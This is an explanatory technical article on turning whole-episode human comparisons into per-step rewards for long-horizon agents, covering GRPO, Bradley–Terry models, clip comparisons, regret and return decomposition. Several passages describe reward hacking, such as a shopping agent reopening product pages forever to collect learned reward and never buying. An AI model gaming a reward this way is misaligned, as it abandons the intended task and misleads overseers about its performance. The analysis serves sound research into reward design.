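# Turning whole-episode human comparisons into per-step rewards for long-horizon agents

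## The problem: one judgement for a whole episode, a reward for each step

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it did, and shifts towards the actions that brought high rewards. For many tasks, such as tidying a kitchen or handling a complaint, nobody knows how to write a rule for calculating the reward, because a good result is easier to recognise than to define. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore fits a reward to people's judgements of the agent's behaviour. Usually, people see two pieces of behaviour and pick the better one.

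A rater can tell which of two attempts at a long task went better, but training the agent requires knowing which of perhaps fifty decisions made it better. Working out how much each decision contributed to the result is the problem of *credit assignment*.

### Episodes, steps and rewards

An *episode*, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task, from the first observation to the last action. A *step* is one decision by the agent. For a robot, a step is a control action, such as a set of motor torques. For a language-model agent, it is a turn, which consists of some reasoning in text and the action that follows, such as running a search or editing a file. A *segment* is a run of consecutive steps from an episode.

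The running example is a language-model agent that has to buy a particular coat from an online shop. In episode A, it searches, inspects one product, inspects another, and buys the right coat. In episode B, it makes the same search and immediately buys the wrong coat. A human rater compares the two episodes and prefers A, which gives one judgement for six steps.

The agent's *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action *a* in each state *s*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, though many algorithms discount later rewards so that they count for less. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onward if the agent follows its policy. The *advantage* of an action is the expected return from taking it and then following the policy, minus the value of the state.

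Suppose that buying the right coat is worth 1 and any other outcome is worth 0. After the search, the agent inspects a product half the time and buys at once the other half. Inspecting first leads to the right coat in 80% of cases, and buying at once does in 20%. The value of the state after the search is then 0.5, the advantage of inspecting is +0.3 and the advantage of buying at once is −0.3. Using these advantages as rewards for the two actions would train the agent to inspect first more often.

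### Why one signal for every step is noisy

Many training methods, including the common ones for language models, follow a *policy gradient*: they estimate which small change to the policy's parameters θ would raise the expected return. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give the general form:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

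∇ log π is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action at step *t* more likely. The weight Ψ sets how far to move and whether to make the action more or less likely. Two valid weights are the total reward of the episode, which is the same for every step, and the advantage of the action at that step. The total reward is cruder, but both give the same gradient on average. A harmless step that appears in a bad episode will also appear in good ones, so the effect of the bad episodes averages out over enough of them.

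If each step independently adds a random amount of equal variance to the total, the number of episodes the agent needs to estimate one step's effect with a given precision grows in proportion to episode length. In a 100-step episode, the total used to weight each step has a hundred times the variance of that step's own contribution, and 99% of that variance comes from the other steps. Schulman and colleagues give the same cause, that the effect of one action on the total is mixed up with the effects of all the earlier and later actions. A proof sketch in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) reaches a similar result for a simplified setting with independent time steps, where a longer horizon only adds noise to the advantage estimates.

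Weighting each step only by the rewards that come after it reduces variance a little, since an action cannot affect the past. But when the only reward arrives at the end, every step still gets the total as its weight, so the variance stays the same. The advantage is a much better weight. According to Schulman and colleagues, it gives almost the lowest variance of any weight, but its true value is unknown and the algorithm has to estimate it. A bad estimate reduces variance but adds bias, which more data will not remove.

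### GRPO: scoring attempts against each other

The usual way to estimate advantages is to train a second network, a critic, that predicts the value of each state. For language models this is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), notes that the critic is typically about as large as the model in training, and that it is hard to make accurate at every token (a word or piece of a word) when only the last token receives a reward. GRPO drops the critic. The model makes a group of *G* attempts at the same task, each attempt gets a score *R*, and the advantage of attempt *i* is its score relative to the group:

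$$\mathrm{Adv}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

In the plain form of the method, every token of every step in attempt *i* receives this one number. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used the formula to train a reasoning model.

If the two shopping episodes form a group, with a score of 1 for A and 0 for B, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5 (some versions compute it slightly differently). The advantage is then +1 for all four steps of A and −1 for both steps of B. This is fair for the two purchases. But the search was the same in both episodes, and the update raises its probability in A and lowers it in B. If the agent had wasted a turn in A inspecting a pair of shoes, that turn would also have received +1.

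*PBSD* (2026), a paper on agents that search for information, writes the GRPO gradient as a sum over turns and tokens. The flaw is that the advantage is outside both sums, so it can't vary within an episode. *ProCAP* (2026) adds that when all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the outcome. This can happen often on a hard task. Researchers have since built versions of GRPO with a separate advantage for each step.

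Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, judges that a shared advantage works reasonably well for one-turn answers of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, such as answers to mathematics problems. The problem is more serious for agents, whose episodes Zhang puts at 10 to over 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. Those figures may overstate typical lengths. Across 32,370 completed agent attempts, *Interlock* (2026) found a mean of 27.6 turns and about 84,000 tokens, with one attempt in twenty running past 51 turns. Some episodes are far longer. Runs of Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

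That last paper also describes an episode that illustrates the problem. The agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two of them changed anything in the outside world. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Spreading a single verdict of "failed" evenly across the episode would penalise all 98 actions equally.

Outcome-only training, which rewards only the result of the whole episode, works on long tasks. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports training programming agents on a success check worth 0 or 1, with a penalty for taking too many steps, in contexts of up to 131,000 tokens. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes this success as puzzling, because one number at the end may be the only feedback on hundreds of thousands of tokens. Step rewards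 are therefore not necessary for learning, but they might make it faster, or make it possible where successes are rare.

### From comparisons to scores

GRPO needs a score for each attempt. A program can compute the score when there is something definite to check, such as whether the right coat is in the basket. When only a person can judge the attempt, the score has to come from that judgement, and researchers mostly ask people to compare attempts rather than rate each one out of ten.

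People find comparing easier than scoring, and they do it more consistently. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, observe that people struggle to give a robot's trajectory a numerical score. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that a score given in isolation has no fixed reference point, while in a comparison each item serves as the reference for the other. The clearest measurements come from judgements of images, so they apply to episodes only by analogy. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), human annotators scored pictures from 1 to 5. The average score ranged from 2.30 for the harshest annotator to 3.65 for the most generous, and the share of scores at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators who compared pairs agreed better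 with the group's consensus ranking. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged image captions both ways, and they were faster and more consistent when comparing.

The standard bridge from comparisons to scores is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It assumes that each episode has a hidden score *R*, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends on the difference between the two:

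$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. An algorithm learns the scores by adjusting *R* to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

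One way to get step rewards from episode scores is to assume that *R* is a sum with one term for each step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made that assumption for short clips. But different step rewards can add up to the same total. Suppose the model has learned to score shopping episode A 2 points above episode B. That lead could come from a reward of 2 for buying the right coat and nothing for anything else, a reward of 1 for each inspection, or a reward of 1 for every step, which gives A four points and B two. All three predict the rater's choice equally well, but only one describes what the rater wanted. More comparisons would help to separate them, for example one between A and an episode in which the agent inspects twelve coats and buys none.

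### One bit per comparison

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, as Bıyık and colleagues point out, and less when the answer is predictable. If the model assigns 88% probability to the rater choosing A, the answer provides about half a bit on average. If each episode has 50 steps, a comparison of two episodes yields at most one bit about 100 decisions, while a good-or-bad label on every step could yield up to 100 bits.

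Success checks also provide little information per episode. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of how much capacity fine-tuning needs, estimates that a policy gradient extracts a roughly constant number of bits from an episode however long it is, while training on worked examples extracts an amount that grows with the number of tokens. At one bit per attempt, the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero provided 5.3 million bits. A computer can generate and check millions of attempts, but it isn't feasible to have people compare millions of hour-long episodes.

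Raters are shown whole episodes because a fragment is often impossible to judge. An agent that opens a third product page may be careful or lost, and the rater can't tell which until the end. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) had people rate clips of simulated robots, and it used 200-step clips because 50 steps were too few to assess the behaviour and much longer clips make the reward harder to learn. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) chose whole trajectories even though they make credit assignment harder, but its comparisons came from a program with access to the true reward, not from people. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, in general, coarse feedback gives people context, while fine-grained feedback is easier to learn from but tedious to provide.

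### Four ways to get step rewards, and how they can go wrong

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on language-model agents and long tasks, finds that researchers repeatedly respond to uninformative outcomes by creating a denser signal for the steps. There are four main ways to do this. The first is to show raters shorter segments, so that each judgement covers fewer decisions. *Return decomposition* keeps the judgement on the whole episode and fits step rewards whose sum reproduces the episode score or explains the comparisons. *Reward redistribution* splits a known or learned episode score among the steps, for instance by how much each step changed a prediction of the final score. *Process supervision* trains on judgements of individual steps, which may come from people, from another model, or from restarting the task at a given step many times and counting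 the successes.

Each of these creates a reward that the agent can collect before finishing the task, and will collect whether or not it finishes. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended goal. Kaufmann and colleagues trace much of it to rewards for behaviour that usually accompanies success but has no value in itself, and the known cases they list include agents that pursue intermediate rewards and never reach the goal. Inspecting products is this kind of behaviour. If the shopping agent learns from the comparison of A with B that each inspection is worth a point, its best plan is to keep opening product pages and never buy a coat.

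## Comparing short segments instead of whole episodes

A rater who compares two 1,000-step episodes gives one answer about 2,000 decisions. Comparing two 20-step clips instead reduces that number to 40. The rater still doesn't identify which steps were good, but the credit is divided among far fewer of them. Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that people could train agents by comparing short clips, and much of the later research on learning from comparisons builds on their algorithm.

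### The algorithm

The system trains two kinds of neural network. One is the agent's policy. The other is a reward model, r̂, which takes an observation *o* and an action *a* and outputs a reward for that one step. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the predicted reward.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, out of the agent's episodes and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or says that they can't compare the two.
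3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, and the agent switches to the updated rewards.

A clip lasts 1.5 seconds for simulated robots (15 to 60 steps, depending on the robot) and about 1.7 seconds for Atari games (25 steps).

To turn the answers into step rewards, the method uses the Bradley–Terry model and assumes that the score of a clip σ is the sum of its step rewards:

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

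A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards pairs that the rater couldn't compare. The formula has no discounting, so a good moment counts the same at the start of a clip as at the end. Christiano and colleagues also assume that one answer in ten is random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when one clip is far better. Without this allowance, one mistake on an obvious pair could badly distort the rewards.

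The system trains three reward models, each on a different random sample of people's answers, and gives the agent the average of their rescaled outputs. It also uses the models to choose which clips people compare. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, uses each model to predict the winner of each pair, and shows people the pairs on which the predictions differ most. This is a rough way to find informative questions, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

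The comparisons continue throughout training because the agent, as it improves, reaches situations that the early clips didn't show. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons show the untrained agent. The rest are collected as it learns, at a gradually falling rate.

### Results with human raters

The first tests used eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward. The raters were mostly contractors who had read a short description of the task, though one of the researchers rated clips for two of the robots. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also replaced the human raters with a program that always chose the clip with more true reward. Depending on the task, a human answer was between half as useful as the program's and equally useful. On the Ant task,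 which uses a four-legged robot, human answers worked better than the program's, apparently because the instructions told raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. Each result with human raters comes from a single training run.

On seven Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons per game gave more mixed results. Agents trained on human answers often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer answers from the program. On Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, and the researchers suspect that short clips of that game are confusing to judge. On the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons did better than one trained on the real score with a comparable algorithm. An untrained agent rarely overtakes another car by chance, so the real score gives it little to learn from, but the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

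The method also worked where no reward function existed. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour to make.

Raters took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so the experiments with contractors each needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. In 2012 and 2014, Akrour and colleagues had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long. These figures show that clips are quick to judge but not how much an agent learns from each one, because the earlier tasks were much simpler.

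### Shorter clips and older comparisons

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time, using the program's answers instead of people's. On the robot tasks, replacing clips with single frames made the results much worse, and matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons.

With human raters, too, longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. When a clip was very short, raters spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the clip's length, and the researchers picked the shortest length at which this was true. The 1-to-2-second clip therefore reflects how quickly people understand a scene, not how long an action takes to have its effect.

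Another test used only comparisons from the beginning of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The early comparisons captured only part of good play, and the agent maximised that part.

### What raters judge

The summed formula assumes that a rater adds up the reward visible in each clip. This sum is the clip's *partial return*. If σ₁ and σ₂ are two segments, *r* is the true reward and "logistic" is the S-shaped function in the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption is:

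$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \mathrm{logistic}\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\right)$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge something else, namely how far the agent's decisions were from the best ones available. They call this *regret*:

$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

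$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \mathrm{logistic}\left(\mathrm{regret}(\sigma_2) - \mathrm{regret}(\sigma_1)\right)$$

V\* is the return expected from a state if the agent acts perfectly from then on. Q\* is the return expected if the agent takes action *a* first and then acts perfectly. The difference Q\* − V\* is the optimal advantage, A\*, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one, so a segment without mistakes has a regret of 0. When each action has only one possible outcome, the values of the states between the first and last cancel, and the regret is the value of the first state minus the sum of the reward collected and the value of the last state.

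Knox and colleagues compare two segments from a task in which every move gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. In the first segment the agent makes two moves towards the goal, and in the second it makes two moves away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts raters will be indifferent. Suppose both segments start five moves from the goal, where V\* is −5. The first segment ends three moves away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven moves away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts raters will choose the first segment 98% of the time, which seems much more plausible.

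The two models can also predict opposite choices. In another example from the paper, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the second contains visible damage, but most people would prefer the second.

In the shopping example, take the two-step segment "search, inspect" from episode A and "search, buy the wrong coat" from episode B. If only the right coat earns a reward, both segments have a partial return of 0. Suppose the success rates in the earlier example, 80% after inspecting and 20% after buying at once, are the best the agent can achieve. Then inspecting has an optimal advantage of 0, and buying at once has one of −0.6. Under the regret model, the rater has a 65% chance of preferring the first segment, although neither segment contains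 a success.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The task was to drive a delivery van across a grid to a destination without hitting sheep or wasting money. Participants first learned the true rewards, expressed in dollars, and drove the van themselves. The regret model predicted their choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. It assigned an average probability of about 57% to the choices people made, compared with about 54% for the partial-return model. Even the regret model therefore leaves most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

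The difference mattered more when the researchers trained agents on these human comparisons. With small samples, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With large samples, both models led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually did slightly better.

People's judgments also depend on their instructions. The contractors in the 2017 experiments were told, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which pushes them towards judging by partial return. On Atari, they also had to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses this influence deliberately. In one experiment, people see each segment's calculated regret or partial return while they compare. In another, they first receive training in one way of judging.

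### When the learned reward is really an advantage

In both models, the chance of preferring a segment depends on the sum of some function *g* over its steps. This function is the reward if raters judge by partial return, and the optimal advantage if they judge by regret. Training finds the *g* that best explains the raters' answers either way, so if they judge by regret, the network that Christiano and colleagues call a reward model is learning an advantage.

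*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when an agent treats this advantage as a reward. If the advantage is exact, the best policy stays the same. The best action in each state has a reward of 0 and every other action has a negative reward, so an agent that always takes the best action gets a total of 0, and no policy can get more. Any mistake lowers the total. In the shopping example, the agent loses 0.6 as soon as it buys without inspecting, whether or not it gets the right coat.

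This reward is also easier to learn from than the true one, because the agent finds out immediately when an action was a mistake. It is an instance of potential-based shaping, which the section on redistribution explains. In simulations on 100 small tasks, agents learned faster from a learned advantage than from the true reward. The 100,000 comparisons came from a program that followed the regret model without error. However, an agent with a learned advantage doesn't strictly need reinforcement learning, because it can take the action with the highest advantage in each state.

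Knox and colleagues use this idea to explain a puzzling feature of chatbot training. Raters compare two replies to the same prompt, and training then maximises each reply's score separately, ignoring the rest of the conversation. There is no good reason to ignore later turns if the score is a reward, but doing so is correct if the score is an advantage, because the rater has already taken those turns into account. Turn-by-turn comparisons would then also be a natural source of step rewards for language-model agents, as long as raters can foresee where each turn leads.

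### Loops that pay for ever

The argument that the best policy stays the same relies on the best action in every state having a reward of exactly 0. Comparisons alone don't guarantee this. If the two segments have the same length, adding a constant to every step reward raises both sums by the same amount and leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The same comparisons therefore fit a reward of −1 per step and a reward of +1 per step equally well. In a task that ends when the agent reaches the goal, −1 makes the agent finish as quickly as it can, while +1 makes it avoid the goal for as long as possible.

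Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing early endings. When a robot fell over, the episode continued and the robot received a penalty. They also presented each Atari game to the agent as one continuous episode. If every episode has the same length, the constant makes no difference. Knox and colleagues (2022) suspect this is one reason fixed-length episodes became standard in the field. The fix suits a walking robot better than a shopping agent, which has to decide when to stop searching and buy.

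Learning errors cause the same trouble in individual states. The 2023 paper describes it using *loops*, segments that begin and end in the same state. If any loop has a positive total reward, an agent that doesn't discount can collect unlimited reward by repeating the loop instead of finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will always end the episode, even in a task where it should continue.

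Suppose every step carries a penalty of 0.01, and the shopping agent can reopen a product page it has already read and return to where it was. The true advantage of doing so is −0.01. If the reward model overestimates this advantage by 0.03, the agent gets a reward of 0.02 for each visit, or 2 for a hundred visits. Buying the right coat is the best action, so its advantage is 0 and the agent gets no reward for it. The agent will therefore keep reopening the page and never buy a coat, even though the raters judged every decision correctly and the reward model's error was small.

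Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid tasks, with comparisons from a program that followed the regret model. In each run, they tried using the learned advantage as a reward and, separately, taking the action with the highest learned advantage. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the total reward of the best loop correctly predicted which method would do better, and in the other two both methods were close to optimal.

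Their remedy is to add steps after the end of the episode. Once the agent finishes, it stays in a final state where each further step has a true reward of 0, and some of the segments that raters compare include these steps. This gives the reward model a fixed reference point, because finishing now has a definite value relative to continuing. On 30 grid tasks, the added steps moved the learned value of the best action closer to 0 at every sample size. The shift was larger with more data, but the value never reached 0.

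A more direct fix is to subtract the highest learned value in each state, so that the best action gets a reward of exactly 0. This removed the difference between the two methods on all 90 grid tasks, but Knox and colleagues advise against it because it could change the best policy if the raters were actually judging by partial return. They also warn that, even with the extra steps at the end, learned rewards often have an arbitrary bias towards finishing or not finishing.

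### Raters with mistaken beliefs

Judging by regret requires the rater to know what the best action would have been. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that raters often don't know this, so their judgments mix what they want with what they wrongly believe. They point out that one reason to build capable agents is to make good decisions where people can't.

In their example, a robot has to reach a treasure on the right side of a grid as quickly as possible. The rater wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left would bring the robot back on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. If the learning algorithm treats this choice as an accurate judgement of regret, it learns that moving left is good in itself. In the leftmost cell, moving left then carries no penalty and moving right does, so the robot pushes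 against the wall forever. This loop also keeps the agent from finishing, but it is caused by the rater's mistake, and more data from the same rater won't correct it.

Marklund and Van Roy propose a third score, the *bootstrapped return*, which is the reward inside the segment plus V, the rater's estimate of what will happen after it. The algorithm learns *r* and V together but gives the agent only *r*. The rater's false belief about the grid goes into V, so *r* still rewards reaching the treasure.

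| Account of the rater | Score of a segment | What the rater needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Sum of *r* | What happened in the segment |
| Regret, with the sign reversed | Sum of A\* | The best action in every state of the segment |
| Bootstrapped return | Sum of *r*, plus V of the last state | Nothing about the future for certain, since V can be wrong |

They tested the idea with two simulated raters on a 5 × 5 grid, one of whom believed that the grid wrapped around. The algorithm recovered nearly the same reward from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step segments to do so accurately. Learning slowed when the rewards the raters expected after a segment were large compared with the rewards within it. Comparing segments that end in the same state helped, because the two estimates of future reward then cancel out. However, few pairs of segments from a long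 task with a language-model agent would end in exactly the same state.

It is still unclear how much raters look ahead in practice. Marklund and Van Roy cite the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, where the learned reward seemed to favour behaviour that usually came before high reward. But in the clearest case, the 1,400 comparisons per task came from a program that counted only the reward inside the clip, so it can't show that people look ahead. The human results on Enduro are better evidence, since those raters rewarded progress towards overtaking.

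### How long a segment should be

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) calculates the benefits and drawbacks of longer segments. Its simulated rater scores a segment by its discounted reward plus an estimate of the reward the current policy will collect afterwards. This is easier than judging regret, because the rater only has to predict the agent's actual behaviour rather than perfect behaviour. The method has no reward model. It shows each pair of segments to many raters, converts the share of votes into an estimated difference in return, and uses that difference to adjust the probability of every action in the segment.

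If the raters can watch *N* steps in total and each segment has *L* steps, the error in the estimated value of a policy is, with probability 1 − δ, at most:

$$\left(\frac{L}{N}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)^{1/2} \Big/ (1-\gamma) \;+\; \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

Here γ is the discount factor and ν is the largest error in the rater's guess about the future. The first term grows with *L* because longer segments mean fewer comparisons for the same viewing time. The second shrinks with *L* because the rater sees more of the outcome and discounting makes the rest matter less. With γ = 0.99, going from 5 steps to 50 makes the first term about 3.2 times larger and cuts the weight on the rater's error from 0.96 to 0.61. This benefit comes entirely from discounting. If a success at the end of a task counts in full however late it comes, the formula gives no reason to expect a somewhat longer segment to help.

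Tests by Assmus and colleagues agree with the formula. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they tried segments of 5 to 40 steps with six viewing budgets, and the best length increased with the budget. In episodes of up to 1,000 steps on three simulated robots, at least one of the segment lengths they tried did better than methods that compare whole episodes. They also tested a language-model task of making text less toxic, using preferences from a toxicity classifier. As the texts got longer, comparing sentences became more efficient, while comparing whole texts became less efficient. However, this task has none of the delayed effects that make credit assignment hard, because a toxic sentence is toxic whatever follows it.

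None of these comparisons came from people. In the robot tests, the program calculated its "guess" about the future from the rewards the agent later collected in that episode, which someone watching only the clip could not know. The tests also used far more votes than people could provide. With 20-step segments and 1,000-step episodes, the set-up implies 2,250 pairs per policy update and 50 votes per pair, or about 11 million votes over 100 updates. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the method only suits cases where feedback is easy to get.

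Other results suggest that segment length sometimes matters little. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that segments of 25 and 200 steps worked about equally well in most tests on a simulated walking robot. The paper attributes this to the repetitiveness of walking, which makes a short segment look much like a long one. *LEMUR* (2026) tested segments of 1, 35 and 50 steps with 300 comparisons per teacher. Its method still worked with the shorter segments, though the longer ones helped somewhat. Single frames had given poor results in 2017, so how much very short segments hurt seems to depend on the task and the method.

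### Training on segments, rewarding single steps

Whatever the segment length, the reward model is trained only on segment totals. The agent then uses the model to score individual steps, which the model was not directly trained to do. Many different step rewards fit the same total, as in the shopping example. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that this mismatch between scoring segments in training and scoring steps in use is a major weakness of existing methods.

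Their solution is to avoid scoring individual steps. PAWS learns an advantage function from comparisons of segments, adds it up over each recorded segment, and then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to segments with a high total. Every action in a segment gets the same weight:

$$w(\sigma) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_t A(s_t, a_t)\right)$$

A small λ concentrates training on the few best segments, and a large λ spreads it more evenly. Since PAWS learns from a fixed set of recordings and its weighting keeps the agent's behaviour close to that data, the agent has less chance to search for behaviour that the learned advantage scores too highly.

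Taranovic and colleagues compared these segment weights with weights for individual steps, using the same learned advantage function. The table gives average success rates for two types of neural network on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door.

| Comparisons per task | Network | Segment weights | Step weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Simple (MLP) | 51% | 40% |
| 50 | Transformer | 52% | 44% |
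| 500 | Simple (MLP) | 78% | 67% |
| 500 | Transformer | 78% | 63% |

Step weights got worse as the training segments got longer, and most of the drop occurred by about 16 steps. In another test, the advantage function learned from 64-step segments. Success fell from 78% when the policy update used 64-step pieces to 64% when it used 8-step pieces. This is direct evidence that a model can rank segments well but score the steps inside them unreliably.

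The labels in these tests came from an expert policy, with the preferred segment being the one whose actions the policy was more likely to take. Another small test used labels from ten people, who each made 50 comparisons on each of two tasks. PAWS had the highest average success rate on both. It clearly led on opening a door, with 86% against 77% for the next-best method, but its lead on pressing a button was only about two points, well within the margin of error. This test compared complete methods, so it doesn't show how much of the lead came from the segment weights.

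The data also suited the method, because the recordings came from four policies of different skill and a segment was therefore usually good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect step weights to do better when good and bad actions alternate within a segment, and they list the equal weighting as a limitation. A language-model agent may well make one serious mistake among many sensible steps. PAWS would reduce the weight of the sensible steps along with that of the mistake, as GRPO does over a whole episode.

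### What happens after the clip

Comparing short clips first succeeded on robot tasks whose rewards depend on positions, distances and speeds, so almost any second of video shows whether the robot is running well. In many longer tasks, a step has its effect much later, and the clip ends before the rater can see it.

Knox and colleagues (2022) prove that if raters judge segments by partial return and never make mistakes, it can be impossible to identify the best policy from their comparisons, however many they make. For example, an agent might choose between ending a task immediately, with a penalty of 10, and taking a longer route of two steps. The longer route is better if each step has a penalty of 4, for a total of 8, but worse if each has a penalty of 6, for a total of 12. A rater who compares single steps gives the same answers in both cases, because 4 and 6 are both less than 10. Comparing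 two-step segments would solve this case, but for any fixed segment length, a longer route causes the same problem. Occasional errors would help, because raters confuse 6 and 10 more often than 4 and 10, so the error rate indicates the size of the gap.

Raters can partly make up for not seeing what happens after a clip ends, but only if they can predict it. Someone who sees a robot moving towards a goal can guess what comes next. It is much harder to guess whether a note that a language-model agent saves at step 3 will be useful at step 40. A 20-step clip is too short to show the agent both saving the note and using it.

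## Fitting step rewards that add up to the episode score

A rater who compares whole episodes sees both the step that saves a note and the step that uses it, so the rater can take the connection into account. But the rater gives only one answer per comparison. Return decomposition divides that answer among the steps by fitting step rewards to many episodes at once.

### Fitting scores and fitting comparisons

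The simplest case is a task in which every episode τ has a known score *R*(τ), such as the distance a robot ran. A reward model r̂ gives a number to each state and action, and training minimises the squared difference between the score and the sum of those numbers over the episode's *T* steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\left(R(\tau) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat r(s_t, a_t)\right)^2\right]$$

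If people have only compared episodes, training fits the Bradley–Terry model as Christiano and colleagues did for short clips, but with sums over whole episodes. With τ⁺ for the episode the rater preferred and τ⁻ for the other one, it minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comparison}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mathrm{logistic}\left(\sum_{t \in \tau^+} \hat r(s_t, a_t) - \sum_{t \in \tau^-} \hat r(s_t, a_t)\right)\right]$$

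Both versions assume that the score is a sum of per-step rewards. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, give examples where this is natural, such as the distance a robot runs or the number of products a factory makes in a given time. It is less natural when steps only have value in combination. If a customer wants both a coat and matching gloves, or neither, the value of buying the gloves depends on whether the coat is already in the basket. A sum can still represent this, but only if the model's state description includes the basket's contents.

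### Estimating the sum from a few steps

Computing the sum means running the reward model on every step to make use of a single score. With 1,000 steps per episode, or with images as observations, this is expensive. The method of Ren and colleagues, *randomized return decomposition*, picks *K* steps at random, adds up their rewards and scales the result up to the length of the episode:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat r(s_t, a_t) \;\approx\; \frac{T}{K} \sum_{t \in \text{sample}} \hat r(s_t, a_t)$$

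The estimate is right on average, but it varies from sample to sample, and this variation adds to the squared error. Ren and colleagues prove that training on the estimate is the same as training on the full sum with an extra penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} + \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[T^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}_t(\hat r) \cdot \frac{1}{K}\left(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\right)\right]$$

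Var(r̂) is the variance of the step rewards within one episode, so the penalty pushes the model towards giving all steps similar rewards. The penalty disappears when the sample includes every step. When the sample is a single step (*K* = 1) and all episodes have the same length, the best fit gives each action the average score of the episodes that contain it, divided by *T*.

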